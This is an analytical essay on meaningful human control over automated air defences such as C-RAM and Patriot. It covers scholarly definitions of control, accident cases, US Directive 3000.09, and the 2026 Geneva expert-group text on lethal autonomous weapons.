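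Crews at least seem to have had more time. On the evening of 17 March, the embassy activated its defences minutes before a drone arrived, according to Shafaq News' *Air defenses at US embassy intercept drone in Baghdad* (2026). Activation may mean only that the sirens sounded and the crew got ready, but a few minutes is still enough time to call the airport.

In its 2015 budget document, the Army requested $4.4 million for C-RAM software, including tests of "dynamic clearance of unplanned fires". Judging by the name, this is a quick check of whether it is safe to fire when nobody has reserved the airspace beforehand. Such a check would help protect aircraft that the system knows about, but would help much less with one whose transponder has failed.

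### Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems

Automated air defences like C-RAM were already common by 2017. That year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) surveyed autonomy in weapons and listed 56 air defence systems, with at least 89 states operating air defences of this kind. Bode and Watts, who cite those figures, also give an estimate of 2,000 close-in weapons on ships in more than 45 navies. States that own such weapons don't necessarily let them fire by themselves, though, and SIPRI's totals don't cover how crews used them.

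Bode and Watts describe in detail 28 systems held by at least 60 states: 11 short-range weapons, including Phalanx and MANTIS, 11 area defences, such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six defences against ballistic missiles. They worked from public material, including manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' factsheets and press reports. For each system they recorded its automated functions and upgrades. Where they could, they also recorded how fast it responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much opportunity a person has to act.

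They found that several short-range weapons had response times of around six seconds and that upgrades generally automated more of the work. They then studied accidents involving four systems, including the 2014 missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and killed 298 people.

From this, Bode and Watts argue that decades of practice have created a norm, or a shared sense of what is appropriate. States have come to accept an operator who has the formal power to decide but only a few seconds to do so and little understanding of the software. Nobody debated this standard publicly, and Bode and Watts worry that it will undercut any treaty that requires meaningful human control. They think the danger is greatest when the operator only supervises the weapon, but add that when a weapon runs at machine speed, a role that requires the operator's approval can in practice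 become a brief chance to veto.

Bode and Watts's catalogue documents well that many states own weapons that can leave a person very little to do. It is weaker evidence that states have lowered their standards of human control, because that depends on how they use the weapons, and response times in automatic mode measure only the machine's performance. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a weapon with automatic functions may not be used in that mode. They call their entries indicative, not definite.

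Evidence from practice is mixed. C-RAM crews approved engagements in 2009 and 2010, and commanders tightened control over Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise the weapon's release even with Phalanx. But the US Army cut Patriot crews' training after 1991 because it trusted the automation, which is one of the clearest examples of the decline that Bode and Watts describe.

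They could answer that official approval is sometimes a formality, and the accidents in which a person approved the shot support this. But an unspoken norm that is compatible with both approval and veto is hard to test. Data on training hours, or on how long crews took per decision in the 1980s and take now, would help more than further entries in the catalogue.

### Objects, a small area and a short time

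The usual reply is that air defences are a special case. Bode and Watts quote a version of this argument from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which otherwise wants strict limits on autonomous weapons. The campaign argued in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and can be overridden by a human. Others add that each engagement is short.

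This is a good reply for a gun firing at mortar bombs over a fenced base, because mortar bombs are uncrewed, the gun reaches only a couple of kilometres, and a burst lasts about four seconds. C-RAM's record against shells is consistent with these limits working.

The limits loosen when the target or the place changes. Airliners also appear on radar, and a weapon intended for other targets killed the people aboard Iran Air 655. Some weapons in this class are also meant for use against more than munitions. Bode and Watts point out that Russia's state arms exporter advertises one upgraded naval gun for use against troops on shore.

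Confining a weapon to a small area protects bystanders only if they are outside that area. In Baghdad, the area includes markets and a hospital. Patriot and Aegis have enough range to cover airline routes, and 17 of the 28 systems in the catalogue are area or ballistic missile defences. An exemption for all air defences would therefore cover mostly weapons to which the small-area argument doesn't apply.

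A burst is short, but the gun may stay switched on for months. Bode and Watts note that the surroundings can change while a weapon runs under supervision. The embassy's gun was in use for most of March, while helicopters and airport traffic presumably came and went. The Campaign's reasoning would be more convincing if it set conditions for a commander to keep checking and returned the gun to human approval when one no longer held.

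## What meaningful human control can amount to in a few seconds

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. A British minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but the defence ministry's own doctrine held that letting a drone fire based on sensor data alone was "only a small technical step" and could be legal. The group pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so an unqualified promise of "human control" rules out very little.

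The word "meaningful" doesn't settle much either. Article 36 (2016) later explained that it mainly marks a gap for states to fill, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of the standard disagree about its content.

A hypothetical night shift makes the rival accounts easier to compare. A C-RAM crew comes on duty at 6 p.m. Five mortar bombs arrive together at 7:10 p.m., a damaged helicopter with a dead transponder diverts to the base at 9 p.m., and more bombs arrive at 3 a.m. If the crew's role is to approve fire, the gun stays in manual mode and the captain presses a button for each salvo. If its role is to supervise, the captain blocks the gun from firing into sectors that known flights will use, switches it to automatic at 6 p.m., and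 watches until morning. The captain has about 18 seconds for each salvo when approving, as estimated earlier, and perhaps half a second to veto when supervising.

### What counts as one attack

In 2013 Article 36 asked for three things in each attack. The people responsible must have information about the target area, the weapon's effects, and why the system suggested a particular target. A human must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

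The approving captain takes a positive action. Whether the captain has enough information depends on what the screen shows and what the captain knows about friendly flights. One press can cover all five bombs because Article 36 accepts that an attack may include several target objects.

The supervising captain also took a positive action, at six o'clock, but it is unclear whether everything the gun fires at until morning belongs to the same attack. Article 36 argues in its 2016 paper that an attack needs limits in space, time or concept. Otherwise a commander could judge a whole campaign acceptable and never judge the separate acts within it, some of which might be unlawful. A machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. The bombs at ten past seven and those at three in the morning look like two attacks, and a single action at six doesn't cover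 both.

But suppose the captain switches to automatic when the alarm sounds and back to manual when the last bomb has landed. This is one human act for one salvo, which is hard to distinguish from approving the salvo. So Article 36's account seems to permit automatic fire for a minute but not for a night. Article 36 gives no figure for the limit and says only that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer time means less control.

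### Whether the decision is informed

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from weapons that militaries already use. They count a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control of the missile, even though the pilot has seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report. They contrast this pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without knowing anything about the target or the consequences.

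On one account, meaningful human control has three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control.

The supervising captain can meet this standard. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences, and they find human control in the rules of engagement, the decision to switch the system on, and the supervisor's ability to switch it off when conditions change, none of which requires pressing a button for each target. An approving captain who presses the button at every tone is like the person with the light bulb. An informed supervisor may therefore have more control than an uninformed approver, even though "in the loop" implies more control than "on the loop".

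The account's strictest requirements concern training. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown lacked at least the first and third components, because the tactical director didn't mean to fire and the crews hadn't learned that the computer could misclassify tracks.

The weakness of Horowitz and Scharre's definition is that it could hardly have condemned supervised defences as a class, because they fitted it to weapons in uncontroversial use. They say that a definition which rules out such weapons is impractical. In a statement to treaty negotiators, CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published the paper, said that the definition's components help to explain how people control weapons now, and took no view on whether states should adopt the concept. Explaining current control is a reasonable aim, but an account drawn from current practice can't show that the practice is good enough, and Bode and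 Watts worry that practice has already lowered the standard.

### Whether the gun responds to the right reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory from the philosophy of free will, in which a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this theory to machines and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, "tracking" and "tracing".

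Tracking means that the whole system, including its crew, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns what would happen if things were different. Applied to C-RAM, it has two halves:

- If the object were a shell heading for the base, the system would fire.
- If the object were something else, such as a helicopter, the system would hold fire.

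A record of correct answers doesn't prove that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it. Patriot's broad criteria failed in the same way with the Tornado. C-RAM's test for a ballistic path is much better, but a bomb's path doesn't show whether a helicopter is flying behind it. The gun accounts for the helicopter only if someone has kept the blocked sectors up to date.

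A captain who approves each firing can supply the responsiveness that the gun lacks, but only if the captain would hold fire on learning of the helicopter. If the captain would press the button anyway, the system is no more responsive than it was without the approval. This difference doesn't show on nights when there is no helicopter, because both kinds of captain would approve firing at the same shells.

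Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a supervisor with half a second to act may be responsible for having chosen automatic mode beforehand.

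The condition fails when the people who understand the weapon aren't the ones who feel responsible for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make sure it is used properly, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something close to this happened with the anti-drone missiles of 2023–24, when engineers had programmed a limit that commanders didn't understand.

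A shot can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control.

### Deciding before the attack

The best argument for exercising control in advance is that people judge better when they have time. At six o'clock the captain can read the flight plan, telephone the airfield and ask which tracks the software gets wrong. In 18 seconds a person can do little more than compare a track with something they already know, so even the approving captain depends heavily on preparation.

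Davidovic's *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) gives the Navy's Aegis system as an example of how human control can work. A commander chooses among settings called doctrines, which can allow automatic fire at one kind of threat and require approval for another. The ship then acts on the commander's intentions without a new decision each time. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. A commander can set limits on time and geography long before anything appears on the radar.

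Brian Cox, whom DiNapoli quotes, argues that even in fully autonomous mode C-RAM applies the judgement of the software engineers who decided what counts as a threat, so that "it is humans, not algorithms, who truly make the targeting decision". This argument is too broad, because every automatic weapon has programmers. By the same reasoning, a gun that nobody had checked for a year would still be under human control. DiNapoli takes the more careful position that less human involvement at one stage has to mean more at another, so a gun that fires by itself needs more testing beforehand and closer oversight afterwards.

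Article 36 replies that information goes out of date. If friendly aircraft turned up unannounced at random, on average once every 48 hours (an invented figure), the chance that at least one had turned up since the captain last checked would be about 2% after one hour and 22% after twelve. Checking every hour would help with any flight that somebody reports before it arrives. It would help less with the damaged helicopter, because its arrival may be the first sign that it has diverted.

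Others doubt that commanders can assess the information they are given. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists six things a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, the risk that an enemy tampers with its software, and the training of its operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that requiring commanders to assess all this doesn't make them able to do it. The objection applies less to C-RAM than to a weapon that roams a battlefield, since the gun does one job in one place. It applies more to a newly arrived commander who has never seen the test results.

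### Judging each use of force

Article 36 has also made a stronger version of its demand, calling for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch likewise asks for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

The practical reason to have a person decide at the time is that only that person can respond to what nobody foresaw. Article 36 also gives a moral reason. It argues that no formula can weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so someone has to make a moral choice, and that obeying the rule has value only because the person could have broken it. C-RAM rarely requires this choice, but it would if a rocket were about to hit an empty vehicle park on the edge of a base and the gun had to fire over a crowded street to stop it. A captain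 who let the rocket land would have weighed the danger to people in the street against the value of protecting the vehicle park, which a gun that checks only whether the impact point lies inside the defended area does not do.

In the best-known case of a person overruling a machine's warning, the Soviet air defence officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that reports of an American nuclear attack were false. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) puts the time he had to decide at 30 minutes, whereas the C-RAM captain has about 18 seconds for a mortar salvo.

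People do not deliberate about morality in 18 seconds, but Horowitz and Scharre would answer that soldiers seldom do so anyway. Troops who enter a room may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in front of them is a combatant. If such a decision counts as human judgement, what matters is the knowledge and training people bring to it. The demand for a judgement on each attack then comes closer to the case for deciding in advance, although a person is still there to notice an exception.

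Davidovic raises a harder objection, that safety can't be the reason for keeping a person to approve targets if tests show that the weapon makes fewer mistakes without one. Someone who wants each decision judged can reply that responsibility and human dignity matter too, but must then accept some loss of safety. That loss is greatest against fast rockets, which may leave no time for approval, and small against slow drones.

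### The operator who takes the blame

A human who can't affect the outcome may be worse than no human at all. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure largely outside their control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

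One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off pumps that would have helped. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make things worse, but other people had designed the control room and put off maintenance.

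DiNapoli finds the same pattern in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or introduced it is known to have faced consequences.

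In C-RAM, the supervisor with half a second to veto is the obvious candidate for what Davidovic calls "pretend human control". If everyone takes the supervisor's presence as assurance that a human is in charge, engineers and commanders have less reason to ask whether the human can do anything. Davidovic describes how this could develop without bad faith. In an imagined trial, operators distrust correct recommendations whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus, so the developers remove that detail from the screen. The operators then correctly accept more recommendations, and the results improve. But each such change also makes it easier to accept any recommendation, which weakens the operator's check.

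The same problem applies to the captain who gives approval. A former C-RAM operator quoted by DiNapoli said that the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track, target and destroy.

Military inquiries don't always make the operator the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. After the two Patriot shootdowns, Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18, and the British board considered causes well beyond the actions of the crew that fired at the Tornado. Elish also gives the Therac-25 as an exception. This computerised radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the blame went to its software and manufacturer, partly because inquiries had taken place before the press reported the accidents. Elish is also writing about public blame, which may differ from what a court decides.

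The crumple zone is therefore a better argument for giving operators real power, or for recording beforehand who is responsible for the criteria, sectors and mode, than for removing operators.

### Control spread over many people

DiNapoli defines human control as generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes, and would rather not ask where the human stands in relation to a loop. Designers, testers, operators and supervisors can all exercise this control, but they don't all need the same knowledge. A soldier can use a mortar without understanding Newton's physics, but no army would issue one whose developers didn't know how it worked.

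The Tornado shootdown supports this view. An investigator who recorded only that the crew was in the loop would have missed other people's decisions about the computer's criteria and the battery's equipment.

Carnegie Council concludes more bleakly from the same complexity that nobody can really oversee the whole system, because no single person can understand the sensors, the data, the code and how they work together. DiNapoli answers a similar objection by pointing out that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. That seems right about knowledge, since a captain needs to know when the gun is likely to be wrong, not how the radar works. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, while a captain who sees only a track that the computer has already classified may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

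Spreading control also risks leaving nobody responsible. DiNapoli thinks responsibility can fall on whoever was at fault. In one example, a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat, but it kills a civilian. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the order was too vague and the commander is mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its developers may be responsible.

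This works when there is one clear fault, but the Tornado's loss involved several. The tracing condition offers some protection because it requires at least one person who knows the weapon's limits and expects to answer for it. In C-RAM, that person could be the officer who chooses the gun's mode, if that officer has seen the test results and has the authority to refuse automatic fire.

The loop terms do convey one thing that DiNapoli's definition leaves out, which is what the gun does when the person does nothing.

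### A class of shells or each shell

Part of the disagreement over meaningful human control is about what the human is supposed to control. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people used the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks, often without specifying which.

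Commentators still disagree about whether deciding on a class of targets amounts to deciding on each member. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between picking one target based on certain data and picking several by a description based on equally good data. Article 36 holds that humans are legally expected to judge each case, and that they give up that judgement if they program it into a machine.

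If five mortar bombs are incoming, there seems to be nothing a captain could learn in time that would be a reason to spare one and shoot down the other four, apart from an aircraft near the line of fire or people underneath it. The computer has already worked out where each bomb will land. If those two risks are accounted for, the decision about mortar bombs as a class settles the decision about each one, and pressing the button five times adds no judgement. Drones are different because one may belong to a friendly unit and another may be unarmed and over a market, and a description such as "slow object approaching from the north" doesn't distinguish them.

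Davidovic's argument also requires the data to be equally good. A description the captain entered at six relies on older information than a look at the screen at ten past seven. The argument therefore supports automatic fire for one salvo much better than for a whole night, and Davidovic and Article 36 might not disagree much about the single salvo.

### A veto that comes too late

DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control and finds that all except Horowitz and Scharre's require the ability to intervene. The other three come from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. DiNapoli thinks the intervention requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states do.

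Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that only modern weapons allow an attack to be stopped in flight. This is a good defence of the approving captain, who can't recall the bullets either, but a weaker one of the supervisor. A person who throws a rock has already chosen the target, but the supervisor has made no choice about this particular track, so the veto is the only human act that concerns it. If the veto comes too late to use, nobody has judged that engagement individually. Human control then rests entirely on the decision to switch the gun to automatic, so that decision should have to meet a higher standard.

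A late veto can still be useful. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, accept that a supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement but can keep the system from continuing. If a supervisor stops a C-RAM gun after three seconds, it has already fired about 225 rounds at its top rate of fire. That may be too late to save a helicopter fired on by mistake, but it could protect a second one.

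Article 36 asks for less here than DiNapoli's comparison suggests. It says that a system that operates for a longer period may need a way to stop it in time, and a supervisor who can switch the gun off between salvoes could provide that. ICRAC, by contrast, wants a way to rapidly suspend or abort the attack itself. A four-second burst may well fail to meet that requirement, whether or not a person approved it.

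### Objects and people

C-RAM's defenders can argue that a gun that shoots at shells needs less human judgement than a weapon that shoots at people. Much of the moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and a mortar bomb has no life or dignity to lose. If the gun destroys a bomb that would have landed harmlessly, the only direct loss is ammunition. This leaves safety as the main reason to involve a person, and tests can show which arrangement is safer.

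Some advocates of human control reject the distinction between destroying an incoming shell and killing a person. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross, who said that decisions to "kill, injure and destroy" must remain with humans, and cites a 2014 paper in which Article 36 extended its concern to material damage. Neither passage explains why the two acts should call for the same judgement.

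A weapon meant for objects can still kill people, as the accidents with airliners and friendly jets show. The standard of human control should therefore depend more on what the gun might hit by mistake and who is underneath than on its intended targets. A ballistic track over empty desert justifies a low standard on both counts, but over the embassy in Baghdad it does so only on the first, because people live underneath.

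## What states' rules require

No treaty specifies how much control a person must have over a gun like C-RAM. The law of war requires those using it to attack only military targets and take precautions for civilians, but has no rule on whether someone must approve each shot. For American crews, the most specific public rule is a Pentagon policy that allows automatic fire under supervision. States have discussed an international standard in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write one.

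### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot.

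The armed services must also test a weapon under realistic conditions and certify that its operators are properly trained. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new input from the operator. Its display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.

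A display like that might have prevented the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, when the tactical director didn't realise that a Patriot launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. But the revised directive had been in force for almost two years when Gettysburg's watch failed to learn that IFF was faulty, so the rule doesn't ensure that crews on older equipment get the feedback they need.

The directive also accepts that some wrongful shots will happen. Minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since the only way to remove the risk entirely is never to fire. The earlier cost model involves the same trade-off, but the Pentagon gives no figure for how many missed shells are as bad as one wrongful shot.

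Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in an urgent case, and four categories of weapon are exempt.

### How the Pentagon would classify the gun

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The computer may still find, track and rank the targets and choose when to fire. A land-based Phalanx in manual mode fits this definition.

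The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if someone can override it. If its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the Pentagon calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, its term for a weapon under human-on-the-loop control.

The boundary depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as one, but a model of aircraft doesn't. A captain who approves fire at five mortar bombs on the screen has selected a specific group. If the captain instead approves fire at anything on a ballistic path for the next ten minutes, that approval covers a class of targets, and the gun is operating autonomously even though a person gave permission. The approval that the Fort Sill instructor described could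 be either kind.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. Phalanx has one, so it would not qualify for this exemption even if its crew always used manual mode. C-RAM has to qualify under a different exemption, for supervised defences.

### Whether C-RAM qualifies for the exemption

That exemption has five conditions. The last column applies them to drones like those that attacked the Baghdad embassy in 2026.

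| Condition | Mortar bombs and rockets | Slow drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An operator supervises and can end the engagement before unacceptable damage | Doubtful if the operator has only half a second | Easier to meet, if the gun waits before firing |
| The target is materiel, meaning equipment | Met | Met |
| The defence is local | Met | Met |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Met | Met by a swarm; doubtful for one drone detected far away |
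| The weapon protects a fixed installation with people in it | Met | Met |

The supervision condition is the hardest to judge because the directive sets no minimum time for a veto and no measure of unacceptable damage. If the loss of one helicopter is unacceptable, a supervisor with half a second to act probably can't prevent it. If the condition covers only longer failures, such as a gun that keeps firing at friendly aircraft, an off switch may be enough. The Pentagon probably intended the second, more permissive reading, since it wrote the exemption for attacks that leave little time.

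"Time-critical" has no definition either. By the earlier estimate, a drone detected at 5 km leaves a person 86 seconds to decide, which hardly seems time-critical. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, not on each shot, so a gun meant for mortar attacks would not lose the exemption whenever a lone drone appeared. But regional commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemption, and a commander who kept the gun in automatic mode for months, mostly against single slow drones, might need that approval.

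Officials probably never had to assess the original C-RAM gun under these rules. It reached Iraq in 2005, seven years before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, and the review applies before development and again before fielding. For newer weapons, officials must document at both stages that an exemption applies.

A weapon that qualifies is exempt only from the senior review. The rules on testing, training, displays, legal review and human judgment still apply. The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Switching from intercepting mortar bombs to intercepting drones over a city with an airport seems to be such a change, since far more of the tracks may be friendly.

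The US Department of Defense's 2012 version was somewhat narrower. It allowed supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limits the exemption to materiel targets but extends it to weapons located away from the base they protect and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that including uncrewed vehicles makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, if it targets only equipment.

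Neither version clearly excludes crewed aircraft. Militaries normally count aircraft as equipment, so a supervised weapon could apparently fire at an enemy bomber without senior review, even though a hit would probably kill the crew. This matters mainly for Patriot, which is designed to engage aircraft, rather than for C-RAM.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The exemption partly supports that criticism. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 would have met most of the exemption's conditions when defending bases against ballistic missiles, so the Army could have fielded it without the review. The rules that still apply to exempt weapons do cover much of what Hawley found wrong with Patriot's testing and training, but they help only if the Pentagon enforces them.

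### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes current weapons as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

The supervisory role is hardly new in air defence, since Phalanx could fire under human monitoring in the 1980s. The change would be to extend it to other kinds of attack, where a target may be a building with people inside and there may be no incoming shell to force a quick decision. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area. It does not appear to change what a C-RAM crew may do.

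A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Taken literally, this contradicts the exemption for supervised weapons. It could be true if switching the gun to automatic counts as the critical decision, the ambiguity that led DiNapoli to reject the loop terms. The official also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That could be true if "AI" refers only to newer tools and excludes Phalanx, whose software follows fixed rules.

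In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but by early December the Pentagon did not seem to have published a successor to its 2023 directive. It may have missed the deadline or changed the policy privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of the rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that the committee added to the annual defence bill in June. They would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review process a legal requirement. Unlike the directive, they would also spell out what human judgment involves:

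- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an engagement.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- They must receive adequate data for monitoring it.
- The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A Phalanx with a working control panel would probably meet most of this list, because none of the items sets a minimum time for a person to intervene. The records could make more difference, because investigators could use them after a wrongful shot to see what the computer had detected and why it classed the track as a threat.

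The committee also wants a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. C-RAM's public record lacks this information, but even with such a store, a crew might not think to report a correct refusal to fire as a near miss.

Enforcement could be difficult. The bill relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The provisions had bipartisan support in committee, but Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so they could still change.

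### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

That phrase comes from a distinction in the law of war. A tank is a military objective by nature because it is military equipment wherever it is. A house is normally civilian, but becomes a military objective by use if soldiers fire from it. A sensor can often recognise a tank, but recognising that a house has become a military objective requires knowing what is happening there.

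The ICRC's summary of its proposal doesn't name any particular weapon, but neither prohibition would probably apply to C-RAM. It doesn't target people, and its response to an object on a ballistic path is about as predictable as an autonomous weapon's can be. The naval gun that Russia's arms exporter advertises for use against troops on shore would be prohibited if it selected those troops automatically.

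Mortar bombs, rockets and purpose-built attack drones are also clearly military by nature, but a hobby drone carrying a grenade may be a target only because of its use. Read strictly, the restriction would then allow the gun to fire automatically at the attack drone but not at the hobby drone, even if both were about to hit the base. States that face hobby drones would probably resist this reading, or argue that adding the grenade turns the drone into a weapon.

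The other restrictions could affect C-RAM more. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC suggested limiting the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, using it only where there are no civilians, and supervising it so that a person can intervene and switch it off in time. An automatic response to one salvo over an isolated desert base would fit these limits fairly well, except perhaps the requirement for timely intervention. Leaving the gun in automatic mode all night at the embassy in Baghdad would probably break several of them, since people live below the line of fire and a half-second veto window gives the operator barely any chance to intervene.

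This would match the rules to the risks more closely than exempting air defences as a class. But a base in a city might have to require approval to fire even at rockets, some of which leave too little time for it. The Red Cross could answer that sirens and shelters still protect people on the base when the gun does not fire.

### The expert group's text of September 2026

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in all to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

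The December 2025 draft *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" and leaves much the same gap. Campaigners noticed that the draft no longer used the stronger word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a September side event whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

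The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the final report a week later in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure that states comply with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

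The word "can" weakens the last requirement, because a crew is safer only if its members have actually learned what the weapon will do. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that ensuring people understand a weapon is difficult, so the new draft required only that understanding be possible.

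The chair also removed a paragraph because some states objected to "shall", which is treaty language, while others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things, so it was probably the draft's commitment not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

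Defensive weapons get no general exemption. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record just before the report's adoption that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. C-RAM can select and engage targets by itself, so it seems to be covered even when the crew keeps it in manual mode. This fits the wider law of war, in which force used in defence also counts as an attack.

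The chair's explanation of a "specific group of targets" closely resembles the Pentagon's. The term covers a particular formation that the personnel have identified, but not a class within which the machine picks its own targets. Programming the gun to fire at anything on a ballistic path therefore doesn't exclude it from the description of a lethal autonomous weapon. News reports such as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) can give the opposite impression by observing that not every automated defence system is a lethal autonomous weapon. That may be true in general, but the chair's explanation is better evidence of what the group agreed.

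Switzerland described the draft as having two tiers, one prohibiting some weapons and the other regulating others. A supervised counter-rocket gun most naturally belongs in the second, so the draft could cover it without banning it. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the draft to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised, including for self-protection, and not to require constant direct control. That reading would permit C-RAM's automatic mode, but it is only one state's understanding, and "self-protection" may not include a base's defence of the people inside it.

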